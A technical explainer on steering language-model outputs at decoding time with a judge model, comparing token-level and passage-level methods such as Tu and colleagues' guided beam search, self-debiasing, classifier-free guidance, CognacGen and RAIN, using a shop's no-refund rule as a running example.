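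For the refund rule, the shop can only approximate soundness. It could ask the judge at the end of each sentence to quote a promise already made, and discard the prefix only if the judge finds one. "You'll have your money back by Friday" is such a promise, but "I understand, and we will" does not yet promise a refund. The judge can still misread a harmless sentence, and each check adds another chance of error. If it wrongly fails 10% of good prefixes at each check and its errors are independent, a good five-sentence reply survives all five checks only 59% of the time. Getting a second opinion before each rejection would reduce these losses, and lowering the prefix's weight instead of discarding it would leave room to recover from a mistake.

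## Steering token by token

Tu and colleagues built a decoding algorithm on the token-level form of Bayes' rule that uses a language model's score in place of the prefix value. They released it in 2023 and published it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference.

### One step of the search

The algorithm is a beam search that keeps $k$ prefixes. To add one token, the program does the following:

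1. It extends each prefix with possible next tokens and keeps the $2k$ extensions to which the generator gives the highest total probability.
2. The judge scores each of these extended prefixes against the description $d$ of the constraint.
3. The program adds λ times the judge score to the total log-probability:

$$\log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda R(y_{\le t}, d)$$

4. It keeps the $k$ extensions with the highest sums.

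The search stops at an end-of-text token or a length limit, and the program returns the prefix with the highest sum. Tu and colleagues used $k = 20$ for single sentences and $k = 5$ for long answers. They also reduced $k$ to 5 for a 40-billion-parameter generator, which otherwise ran out of memory.

Suppose $k = 1$ and the reply so far is "I've marked your order for". The generator gives "refund" a probability of 0.5 and "review" a probability of 0.3. The judge scores the two extended prefixes 0.1 and 0.9, and the program uses the logarithms of these scores as $R$. At λ = 1 the sums are −3.00 for "refund" and −1.31 for "review", so "review" wins. If the program samples instead of taking the winner, the relative chances of the two words depend on λ:

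| λ | "refund" | "review" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.23 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

A search with $k = 1$ switches from "refund" to "review" once λ exceeds the value where $0.5 \times 0.1^{\lambda} = 0.3 \times 0.9^{\lambda}$, which is ln(5/3) / ln 9, or about 0.23. A sampler at λ = 1 still writes "refund" about one time in six. If the scores are accurate prefix values, that is the right share, because one in ten of the replies that continue with "refund" would have complied, for example by going on to "refund assessment".

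A judge that assesses only the words so far might give "marked your order for refund" a score of 0.5, since nobody has promised anything yet. At λ = 1, the two words would then have chances of 48% and 52%, so the steering would have little effect.

The judge is also limited to the tokens that the generator proposes. If both top candidates lead to a promise, the program has to take one of them. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem for required keywords by adding the keywords' tokens to the candidates at every step, but a prohibition doesn't specify any tokens to add.

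### What the derivation leaves out

Tu and colleagues derive their method by applying Bayes' rule to the prompt $x$ itself. In full, the rule is

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; p(x \mid y_{\le t})}{p(x \mid y_{<t})}$$

The derivation drops the denominator. That does no harm when the program compares candidates that extend the same prefix, because they all share the denominator. But a beam search also compares candidates that extend different prefixes, and the derivation then sums over all the steps. With the denominators in place, nearly everything in that sum cancels:

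$$\sum_t \big[\log p(x \mid y_{\le t}) - \log p(x \mid y_{<t})\big] = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$$

The evidence counts once, for the finished text. Without the denominators, the sum would include a score for every prefix, so the constraint would count 30 times in a 30-token reply.

Suppose the generator assigns two 30-token replies the same probability, and the judge scores both finished replies at 0.95. At each of the first 20 tokens, the judge scores the first partial reply at 0.7 and the second at 0.9, and after that their scores are equal. A program that added the full log score at every step would favour the second reply by a factor of $(0.9/0.7)^{20}$, or about 150, even though the finished replies have the same score. It would also favour short replies, because each additional token adds another negative number.

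The search avoids this mistake because its decoding rule adds only the score of the current prefix, which replaces the score from the previous step. The last line of the derivation, however, adds a new score at each step, so implementing that line instead of the decoding rule would count the constraint repeatedly.

When sampling, by contrast, a program that follows a single prefix can multiply by the full score at every step, provided it normalises the candidates' probabilities each time. A prefix's value is the average value of its extensions, weighted by the generator's probabilities, so normalising divides by the previous prefix's value, which is the missing denominator. The correction is exact only with true prefix values and λ = 1. With a judge's approximate scores or a different λ, some of the repeated counting remains.

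The derivation's next step puts the prompt back into the generator's term, replacing $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ with $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. The generator needs the customer's message as input, but the program now conditions on the prompt twice, once through the generator and once through the score. If the description $d$ were the prompt itself, the product would be proportional to $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, p(x \mid y_{\le t})^2$, which gives the prompt twice its proper weight. In the keyword test, the prompt already included an instruction to use the keywords, so the score mostly added emphasis to it. That may well be useful, but the result is no longer the conditional distribution that the derivation was meant to produce.

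For a constraint that isn't in the prompt, Bayes' rule requires $p(C \mid x, y_{\le t})$, so the judge needs the prompt as well as the output. Tu and colleagues' score depends only on the output and the description. If a customer asks, "So I'll get my money back?", the reply "Yes, of course" promises a refund, but a judge can't detect that from the reply alone.

Ahmed and colleagues follow the rule more closely by estimating the prefix value itself. For each of the generator's top candidate tokens, their algorithm samples possible continuations, estimates the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, and adds the logarithm of that estimate to the token's log-probability. To save computation, it replaces the scoring model with a linear approximation around each sample. This requires the scoring model's gradients, which a judge accessed through a commercial API doesn't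 provide.

### Results with the models of 2023

Tu and colleagues tested the search on two tasks. In the first, the generator had to write a sentence containing several given words, and they measured the average share of those words that appeared in the output. In the second, it used three retrieved documents to answer questions from ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers. The retrieved text served as the description of the constraint, and they measured the share of three reference claims that the answer supported. All figures are percentages.

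| Task | Generator | Greedy | Beam search | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 87.5 | 93.3 |
| Keywords | Falcon-40B-Instruct | 88.7 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Keywords | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Long answers | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 29.8 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Long answers | Vicuna-13B | 21.1 | 22.2 | 26.3 |
| Long answers | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 47.9 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

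The keyword gains are clearer. The generated sentences also overlapped more with human-written ones, although some read oddly. Every λ from 1 to 10 raised Falcon-7B's coverage on the development data, but very large values lowered overall quality.

The gains on long answers are small, and another test makes them harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents in the constraint with the reference claims themselves, so that the score favoured the claims used in the evaluation. Vicuna's result rose to 41.5%, but LLaMA-2, the stronger model, scored 48.5%, slightly below its result with ordinary beam search. People who assessed answers to 30 questions found 70% of the claims supported with steering and 67% with beam search, a difference of about three claims in 90.

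In the toxicity test, the program reweighted the generator's top 50 tokens at each step and then sampled. It wrote 25 short continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, as scored by Perspective API, fell from 0.215 to 0.125. The phrasing also became less varied. The ratio of distinct three-word sequences to text length fell from 0.843 to 0.762 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and from 0.745 to 0.574 for a second generator, Alpaca-7B. Tu and colleagues left LLaMA-2-13B-Chat out of this test because its toxicity probability was already close to 0.01 without steering.

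Steering was slow, taking 4.8 seconds to write a keyword sentence, compared with 1.0 for greedy decoding and 1.5 for beam search. A long answer took 63.2 seconds with steering, 10.2 with greedy decoding and 22.1 with beam search. Newer hardware would shorten all of these times, but steering would still be relatively slow because the judge has to score $2k$ prefixes for every token. With $k = 5$, a 100-token reply needs about 1,000 judgements.

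### Inviting the fault and suppressing it

A program can also use a description of the constraint without asking for a verdict on each candidate. The steering method of Schick and colleagues, *self-debiasing*, runs the generator twice at each step. The first run uses the ordinary input $x$, which here includes everything written so far. The second run puts an invitation to misbehave in front of it, such as "The following text contains a threat:". For each word $w$, the program computes the difference

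$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{invitation}, x)$$

A negative difference means that the invitation made the word more likely. The program then multiplies the word's ordinary probability by

$$\alpha(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and normalises. In the experiments, α could not fall below 0.01.

For the shop, the invitation could be "The following reply promises a refund:". Suppose it raises the probability of "refund" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers that of "review" from 0.3 to 0.1. Then $\Delta$ is −0.3 for "refund", and at λ = 10 its original probability is multiplied by $e^{-3}$, which gives about 0.025. "Review" stays at 0.3, so between these two words "refund" has about an 8% chance.

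Two runs are enough for the whole vocabulary because of Bayes' rule. If the invitation worked perfectly, the ratio $p(w \mid \text{invitation}, x) / p(w \mid x)$ would be proportional to the probability that a text continuing with $w$ has the fault. GeDi's comparison of two labelled distributions relies on the same fact. But self-debiasing uses the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio, so it barely changes the probabilities of rare words. If the invitation makes a word ten times as likely, but only from 0.001 to 0.01, then λ = 10 lowers its probability by only 9%. This λ therefore isn't on the same scale as the steering strength used so far, which helps explain why Schick and colleagues tried values up to 100.

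They tested GPT2-XL on 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, while suppressing six attributes at once. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Setting | Average share of texts with an unwanted attribute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

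Filtering out 403 banned words lowered the average to 27.2%, about the same as λ = 10, and combining the two lowered it to 22.2%. Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found the unwanted attributes half as often at λ = 100 as without steering. They also rated the steered text slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity.

Schick and colleagues give two reasons for not simply telling the model to avoid the fault. Models of the time handled negation badly. Also, a text introduced by "The following text is not racist" is probably one that somebody might mistake for racist, so the instruction draws the model towards the subject. Self-debiasing doesn't change the relative probabilities of unsuspicious words.

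But the method suppresses a word without regard to how the sentence uses it. After "I can't promise a", the invitation still makes "refund" more likely, so the program suppresses it even though the shop wants that sentence. A judge reading the full sentence could pass it. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm often suppresses harmless words and that it evaluates each word without access to the words that follow. Each additional attribute also requires another run of the model at every token.

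Later methods contrast prompts in both directions. Under *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, the program runs the generator with and without an instruction and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{without}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w \mid \text{with}) - \log p(w \mid \text{without})\big] + \text{constant}$$

At γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting. Suppose adding the shop's rule to the prompt changes the probabilities of "refund" and "review" from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.5. If the model chooses between only these two words, the chance of "refund" is 37.5% at γ = 1 and 7% at γ = 3. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) tested strengths from 1 to 6 on a small chatbot, using the model's default system prompt, rather than no instruction, as the baseline for guidance. At γ = 3, the guided reply matched the system prompt better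 than the ordinarily prompted reply in 75% of comparisons, and it remained as relevant to the user's message.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, start with each candidate token's probability given a stated principle. They multiply it by the ratio of that probability to the probability without the principle, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Their formula also includes the ratio for the previous token, but as written, that ratio is the same for every candidate and cancels during normalisation. The result is classifier-free guidance with γ = 1 + 1/β. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a positive prompt with an explicitly negative one, which is closer to self-debiasing.

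All of these methods amplify an effect that the prompt already has. If the instruction has no effect on the generator, the two distributions are the same and no value of γ will separate them. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit and assume a model that can follow the principle but does so only partly.

### Listing the words to avoid

Chen and colleagues worked on prohibitions that depend on knowledge, such as listing British citizens without mentioning a politician. Their method, CognacGen, adjusts the generator's logits $o$ directly:

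$$p(w) = \text{softmax}\big(o + \alpha\, o^{\text{topic}} - \beta\, o^{\text{constraint}}\big)_w$$

Each of the two guidance vectors contains a 1 for every token on its list and a 0 for every other token. Steering divides the odds of each token on the constraint's list, relative to unlisted tokens, by $e^{\beta}$ (about 20 at β = 3), whether the token is a clear violation or a borderline one.

The program can compile the lists in three ways. In the first, the generator completes the name it is about to write, and the program asks a model a yes-or-no question such as "Is pinot noir a type of wine?" The model acts as a judge of the name, but without being given the sentence. In the second, the program asks for examples of wine and takes the most probable next tokens of the answer. In the third, the model writes out a whole list of examples, and the program stores them as a tree, so that after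 "pinot" only "noir" and "gris" are on the list.

The tree greatly improves *instruction conformance*, the share of outputs that stay on topic and respect the prohibition. On a test built from Wikidata, a database of facts, CognacGen scored 35.8% with the tree and 10.4% without it, mainly because text generated without the tree wandered off topic. The yes-or-no version scored 22.8%, and self-debiasing 19.8%. A version with perfect lists from the database scored 73.0%, so the model's incomplete knowledge accounts for much but not all of the shortfall.

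Chen and colleagues then gave models the topic and the prohibition as ordinary instructions. CognacGen needed some training to produce the lists from instructions worded in different ways.

| Model | Parameters | WordNet test | Wikidata test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| CognacGen with GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 32.4% | 31.8% |
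| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 49.0% | 41.9% |

The steered small model beat GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. But InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did better than both with only a prompt. Size alone can't explain InstructGPT's lead, because GPT-3 is just as large.

Lists work for categories with known members, like wines or politicians. The shop can't list every way of promising a refund, so it could keep only the idea of penalising a candidate and replace the list with a judge that scores the whole prefix.

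### Is an instruction in the prompt enough?

InstructGPT's result suggests that a generator that follows instructions may not need steering. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) tested this by using Mistral 7B Instruct to compare a one-line instruction with several decoding methods, including FUDGE and NeuroLogic A*esque, which completes the text after each candidate token and scores the result. People rated from 1 to 10 how well each output met the requirement. One of the paper's authors wrote all the human-written texts in the study.

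| Requirement | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Instruction in the prompt | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.86 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.11 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalist | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.53 | 7.44 |

The instruction beat both decoding methods on every requirement, but by only 0.02 points on sensationalism. On the others, it led the better method by 0.38 to 0.68 points, compared with standard deviations of 0.38 to 0.51. It did less well on some requirements that a program can check. NeuroLogic wrote exactly two sentences every time, compared with 92% of the time for the instruction. But with a ten-word limit, the instruction succeeded 78% of the time and NeuroLogic 8%. Neither ever produced a text with exactly two verbs.

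Ashok and Póczos mention an instruction only when describing the prompting methods, so they appear to have tested steering as a replacement for a prompt, whereas a shop would use both. Tu and colleagues came closer to testing the combination, because they gave every decoding method the same instruction in their keyword comparisons. Falcon-7B's rise from 88.7% to 93.3% was therefore a gain over prompting alone, although Falcon-7B is a weak model.

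A more recent comparison is more favorable to the older methods. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 systems on the same data and scored them with the same classifiers. Most did worse than their original papers had reported, and DExperts, which steers with two small trained models, produced the intended sentiment only 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. But GeDi, steering a GPT-2 model, reached 91.2% on sentiment and 84.0% on topic, compared with 90.7% and 55.6% for LLaMA-2 70B Chat given an instruction.

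The two papers' findings conflict most clearly on controlling topic. Ashok and Póczos relied on human readers, whereas Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers trained on one collection of news articles. Those classifiers may favour systems that learned their topics from similar data. Scores also varied with the classifier, with GeDi's for sentiment ranging from 81% to 97.6%. The prompted models were from 2023, so the paper's date is a poor guide to prompting today.

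Newer models still break rules in their prompts when the prompts contain many rules. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the system prompt of a text adventure game. The pass rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two other models all fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though no rule conflicted with the user's request. Real system prompts in their collection contained 5.1 rules on average. Mu and colleagues also found that classifier-free guidance improved adherence to system prompts, so a token-level method can improve on prompting alone.

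It is less certain that token-by-token steering adds much to a well-trained model. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested methods that change token probabilities to make answers more truthful. These methods use internal signals or small trained components instead of a stated constraint, so they are only loosely related to judge-based steering. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the best trained component scored 2.0 percentage points below greedy decoding on 817 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Three earlier methods, tested on 100 or 200 questions, also scored 1 to 2 points below greedy decoding. Prompting the model to reason before answering raised the score by 12.0 points on 200 questions.

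Sun's results also show how much such comparisons depend on the judge. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, the score rose by 3.1 points with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and fell by 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra, on the same texts. A team that uses the same judge to steer the text and to measure success could easily mistake a higher score from that judge for better text.

These studies steered generators from 2024 or earlier, and current models follow instructions better. For a single rule like the shop's, it makes sense to first put the rule in the prompt and count how often replies still break it. If 3 in 100 do, redrafting only the replies that an accurate judge rejects would take an average of 1.03 drafts per accepted reply. Tu and colleagues' search took five to six times as long as greedy decoding, and that slowdown would apply to every reply, including the 97 that already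 follow the rule. Token-level steering makes more sense when the generator breaks the rule in nearly every draft, because generating full drafts until one passes would then take even longer.

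## Steering passage by passage, with search and backtracking

A program can call the judge after each phrase, sentence or reasoning step instead of at every token, and search among several versions of that passage.

### What a longer passage changes

A whole sentence gives the judge more information than a partial one. "I've marked your order for refund" could still end harmlessly, but "I've marked your order for refund, so expect the money on Friday" leaves little doubt. Judging whole sentences also takes far fewer calls, so the shop can use a slower and better judge. *Judge Decoding* (2025) studies large models that check short drafts by small ones. It rules out prompted judges for that job because they need long prompts and often written reasoning, and because they evaluate full answers, while the drafts are short and sometimes incomplete. Both objections are weaker when the judge reads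 a sentence at a time.

Choosing at every sentence can also beat choosing among complete drafts. Suppose a reply to an angry customer must not promise a refund, but each sentence the generator writes has an independent 50% chance of promising one (an exaggerated rate). A five-sentence reply then complies one time in 32. If the generator writes four complete drafts, 20 sentences in total, at least one complies only 12% of the time. If it instead writes four versions of each sentence, also 20 sentences, and a perfect judge picks one that doesn't promise a refund whenever there is one, 72% of replies comply.

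An imperfect judge's errors accumulate over a reply. For example, if half of the generated sentences contain a promise, the judge might pass 20% of those and fail 10% of the harmless ones. If the program rewrites each sentence until it passes, 18% of the accepted sentences will then contain a promise, and only 37% of five-sentence replies will be free of one. The generator also builds on the accepted text, so if the judge misses a promise of money, the next sentence may explain when the money will arrive.

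A long passage can also mix good and bad text. Rejecting "Thank you for the photos, and you'll have your money back by Friday" throws away a good opening. Short passages of a fixed number of tokens reduce this waste, and *STARS* (2025) gives another reason to use them. When a program generates passages in parallel, those of equal length finish together, but if their lengths vary, the whole batch waits for the longest. However, a fixed cut can fall right after "your money", which again leaves the judge with a fragment.

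### How RAIN searches

RAIN, the method of Li and colleagues, uses one model as both generator and judge. It can try a continuation, judge it and go back before committing to any text. This resembles Monte Carlo tree search, which *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) divides into four phases: follow promising branches to the edge of the tree, add new continuations there, complete the text, and record the result along the path. RAIN judges the unfinished text instead of completing it first.

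The program starts from the text written so far, the *root*, and does the following:

1. The generator proposes several short continuations, which the paper calls token sets.
2. The program picks the token set with the highest value of

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is the average judge score of the texts tried through that set, $p$ is its probability under the generator, $n$ is the number of times the program has visited it, and $N$ is the total number of visits to it and its rivals. The constant $c$, which was 2 in the experiments, sets how much the program favours probable sets that it has rarely tried.

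3. If the chosen set already has continuations, the program chooses among those in the same way, until it reaches a set that has none.
4. The judge reads the whole text up to that point. As described earlier, it answers twice with the option labels swapped, so the score is −1, 0 or +1.
5. The program includes this score in the average of every set along the path and raises their visit counts.
6. The generator proposes continuations of the new endpoint, and the program returns to the root.

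The search stops when it has run a minimum number of times and the most visited set at the root has a high enough average, or when it reaches a maximum number of runs. The program then commits the most visited set, adds it to the root, and starts searching again. It can't revise committed text.

Suppose the reply so far is "I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken." The generator proposes three continuations: "You'll get your money back" with probability 0.5, "We will" with 0.3 and "The returns team" with 0.2. The first three number columns show the formula's value for each continuation before the program chooses. At the first search all three values are zero, so the program takes the most probable continuation.

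| Search | "You'll get your money back" | "We will" | "The returns team" | Text the judge reads after the apology | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | You'll get your money back | −1 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | We will | +1 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 1.42 | 0.57 | We will refund you in full | −1 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.69 | The returns team | +1 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 | The returns team will write to you | +1 |
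| 6 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.30 | The returns team will write to you within two days | +1 |

If the search ends here, the program commits "The returns team", which has three visits. The judge had passed "We will" because those words promise nothing, but in the third search the program followed them to a promise, and their average fell from 1 to 0. Looking ahead in this way partly makes up for a judge that considers only the words so far. The average still isn't the prefix value, because the program chooses which continuations to try instead of drawing them at the generator's own rates.

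RAIN has two further features. When a text gets a score, the program takes each set along the path and also applies the score, at a reduced weight, to any alternatives that are similar enough to that set in meaning. And when all the continuations of a set are alike and score badly, the generator adds another continuation. In a test, prompts designed to make the model misbehave succeeded 19% of the time against the full method and 25% of the time without these two features. Removing the bonus for rarely tried sets as well raised the success rate to 27%.

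### What RAIN achieved

Li and colleagues tested RAIN mainly on questions that tend to provoke harmful answers, using open models from 2023. They compared it with generating a single ordinary answer and with letting the model pick one of 500 sampled answers. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless.

| Model | Accuracy of its self-evaluation | Harmless: one answer | Harmless: pick from 500 | Harmless: RAIN |
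|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

For LLaMA 30B, RAIN took 4.4 times as long as ordinary generation, while writing 500 samples took 500 times as long. GPT-4 rated the larger models' answers about as helpful with RAIN as without it, and the smaller models' answers slightly less helpful.

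The comparison with 500 samples may make the search look better than it is. If the program chose among the samples by the same score of −1, 0 or +1, hundreds of them probably tied for first place, and picking one was no better than taking the first answer that the judge passed. With a finer score, the program might have made much better use of the 500 samples.

The table doesn't establish that a better judge brings a larger gain. RAIN removed 14% of LLaMA 7B's harmful answers and 83% of LLaMA 30B's, but the larger model probably also proposed better alternatives, which would help under any judge. And LLaMA-2 13B doesn't fit the pattern. Li and colleagues report that it judged its own answers with only 61% accuracy, yet RAIN raised its share of harmless answers from 91.1% to 98.3%, removing 81% of the harmful ones.

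Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure. If the accuracy test contained the same mix of answers that each model normally gave, a judge that labeled every answer "harmless" would have scored 64% for LLaMA 7B and 82% for LLaMA 30B. Both scores are higher than the models' actual self-evaluation accuracy, even though such a judge couldn't steer anything. The false acceptance and false rejection rates would be more informative, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

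GPT-4 supplied both the labels for the self-evaluation test and the grades for the final answers, so a model that made the same mistakes about harm as GPT-4 would look like an accurate judge and also appear to gain from steering. Ten people also graded LLaMA-2 13B's answers and put harmlessness at 89.5% without RAIN and 96.6% with it, almost the same gain that GPT-4 found. That improvement is probably real, but nobody repeated the self-evaluation test with human labels.

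LLaMA 7B's gain is puzzling because its judgments were close to random. The percentages in the table all fit a test of 202 questions. If so, the gain amounts to ten answers and may be chance. But the same model clearly benefited on another task, where RAIN steered it towards positive film reviews and raised the positive share from 62.1% to 82.1%. Recognising a favourable review is presumably easier for a small model than recognising harm, so a judge's accuracy on one constraint is a poor guide to how well it can steer towards another.

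### Scoring one reasoning step at a time

RAIN uses the generator's probability to decide what to explore. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, make it part of the score. Their passages are steps in solving a problem, such as lines of a short program that calculates the answer. After each step $s_t$, the same model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the step is correct, and the probability of the option "Correct" is the confidence $C(s_t)$. The score of a chain of steps is

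$$\prod_t P(s_t)^{w}\; C(s_t)^{1-w}$$

where $P(s_t)$ is the generator's probability for the step, given everything before it, and $w$ is a weight, which they set to 0.5. With equal weights, the ranking is the same as for $P$ times $C$, so this corresponds to a steering strength of 1. Anyone who wants to reuse another weight should check its direction, because the paper attaches it to the generator in the main formula and to the judge in a later analysis.

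The formula multiplies by a judge score at every step, which would count the constraint repeatedly if each score covered the whole text so far, but here each question concerns only the newest step. Multiplying the chance that each step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, gives the chance that all of them are. The shop could likewise ask whether the *latest sentence* promises a refund. It would have to account for sentence length, because a long sentence has a much lower probability than a short one, and that difference can outweigh the judge's score.

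In the main experiments, the program kept five chains, sampled 16 next steps for each, and chose five of the 80 results. It can take the five with the highest scores or draw five at random, favoring high scores. The random draw keeps the chains more varied, which makes a majority vote over the final answers more useful.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, from 72.0% with a single chain to 80.2%. A majority vote over independently sampled solutions reached 80.4% with about a quarter of the tokens. Combining the search with a majority vote reached 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens per problem, compared with 7,400 for the vote alone.

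Much of the gain came without the judge. Searching by the generator's probability alone reached 77.1%, a gain of 5 points, and adding the judge raised that by about 3 more. Searching by the judge's confidence alone reached 74.5%.

Xie and colleagues also ran a smaller search with Llama-2 13B, using about as much compute as a majority vote. On GSM8K, the search scored 46.1% and the vote 41.8%. On two sets of commonsense questions, the search scored 0.4 points lower than the vote. They attribute this to shorter chains of reasoning, which contain fewer errors for step-by-step judging to catch. Their analysis of Codex as the judge suggests another reason, since it gave right and wrong answers to commonsense questions nearly the same scores. It gave high scores to wrong steps that sounded plausible, and lower scores to correct steps with clumsy variable names or cautious phrases like "it seems".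 A customer-service reply is short and depends on how people understand language, so it has more in common with the commonsense questions than with GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

### Rating the potential of a partial answer

In a more recent experiment, Zhang and colleagues give the judge the question, the checklist for a good answer and a partial answer. The judge estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that the same generator would continue the partial answer into a complete, high-quality one. Under the prompt's instructions, sound but incomplete text can score highly, and text with an error that is hard to recover from should score low. This estimate is close to the prefix value, with quality in place of a yes-or-no rule.

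At each step the generator writes N continuations, each ending at a line break, and the program keeps the B best unfinished answers. It sets finished answers aside, and after at most 30 steps the judge chooses among them. The generator is never given the checklist. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, used the same checklist to grade answers to 200 questions in each subject, scoring them out of 100.

| Subject | Generator | Judge | Direct answer | N = 4, B = 1 | N = 8, B = 2 | N = 20, B = 5 |
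|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
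| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |

The small generator's score in medicine almost doubled, from 26.4 to 52.3, matching the direct answer of a model five times its size. But in science, Llama-3.1-8B always scored below its own direct answer, even with 20 continuations per step.

If the program had picked each continuation at random, it should have scored about 55, because random picking amounts to ordinary sampling, which is how the generator wrote its direct answers. With the smallest budget and GPT-OSS-20B it scored 40.5, so something in the procedure was choosing worse text or damaging it.

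When the judges picked from finished drafts, the result beat the direct answer in every setting, including this one, so they could recognise good science answers once they were complete. This suggests that the problem lies in scoring partial answers. A line of a scientific explanation may be a heading or half a derivation, and a judge may score a line that already seems to satisfy the checklist above one that sets up a sound argument. With B = 1, the program can't return to the alternatives it dropped. Keeping five partial answers gives some protection against such a mistake, which fits the recovery from 40.5 to 51.0, although N also grew, so the program had more to choose from.

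The 30-step limit may explain part of the loss. It would cut off an answer with many short lines, and a larger generator may write more of those, especially in science. But the limit can't explain all of it, because the choice of judge changed scores by about 4 to 5 points under the same limit, with Qwen3-30B-A3B beating GPT-OSS-20B in all 12 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B also had less room to improve, since its direct science answers were the best of the four starting points, but that would explain a small improvement rather than a loss.

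The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Repeating it without the limit and with random choices in place of the judge's would show how much the judge's choices hurt the results.

### Prompted judges against trained scorers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, did include random choice. They tested ten language models trained as judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. The generator wrote ten versions of the next line, the judge compared them in pairs, and the program extended the best five. In the prompt, the researchers told the judge that the response might be unfinished and asked it to consider how promising the response was.

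They measured results on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of greedy decoding and 1 is that of a perfect judge:

$$h = \frac{\text{accuracy with the judge} - \text{greedy accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with a perfect judge} - \text{greedy accuracy}}$$

Most judges did better than random choice, which scored −0.139, but the best judge, with 70 billion parameters, reached only 0.138. A *process reward model*, which is trained to score individual steps and can't be given a new requirement, reached 0.195 with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, the judges struggled to improve on their results from choosing among complete answers, despite making many more comparisons. Judges much smaller than the generator tended to make its answers worse.

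If the generator first completes each candidate, the judge can compare finished answers instead of partial ones. In mathematics this helped seven of the ten judges, some of them a great deal, but in programming it helped five and hurt five. Judges that were good at ranking finished answers usually gained, while weaker ones tended to do better with partial answers, perhaps because they had less text to evaluate.

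These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and none had been trained on partial responses. A current model with a good prompt might catch up, but the results suggest testing a judge on steering itself. Zhou and colleagues found that small judges were nearly as good as large ones on a standard benchmark of finished answers. The small judges were clearly worse at steering, probably because candidates from a single generator resemble each other more than answers from different models do.

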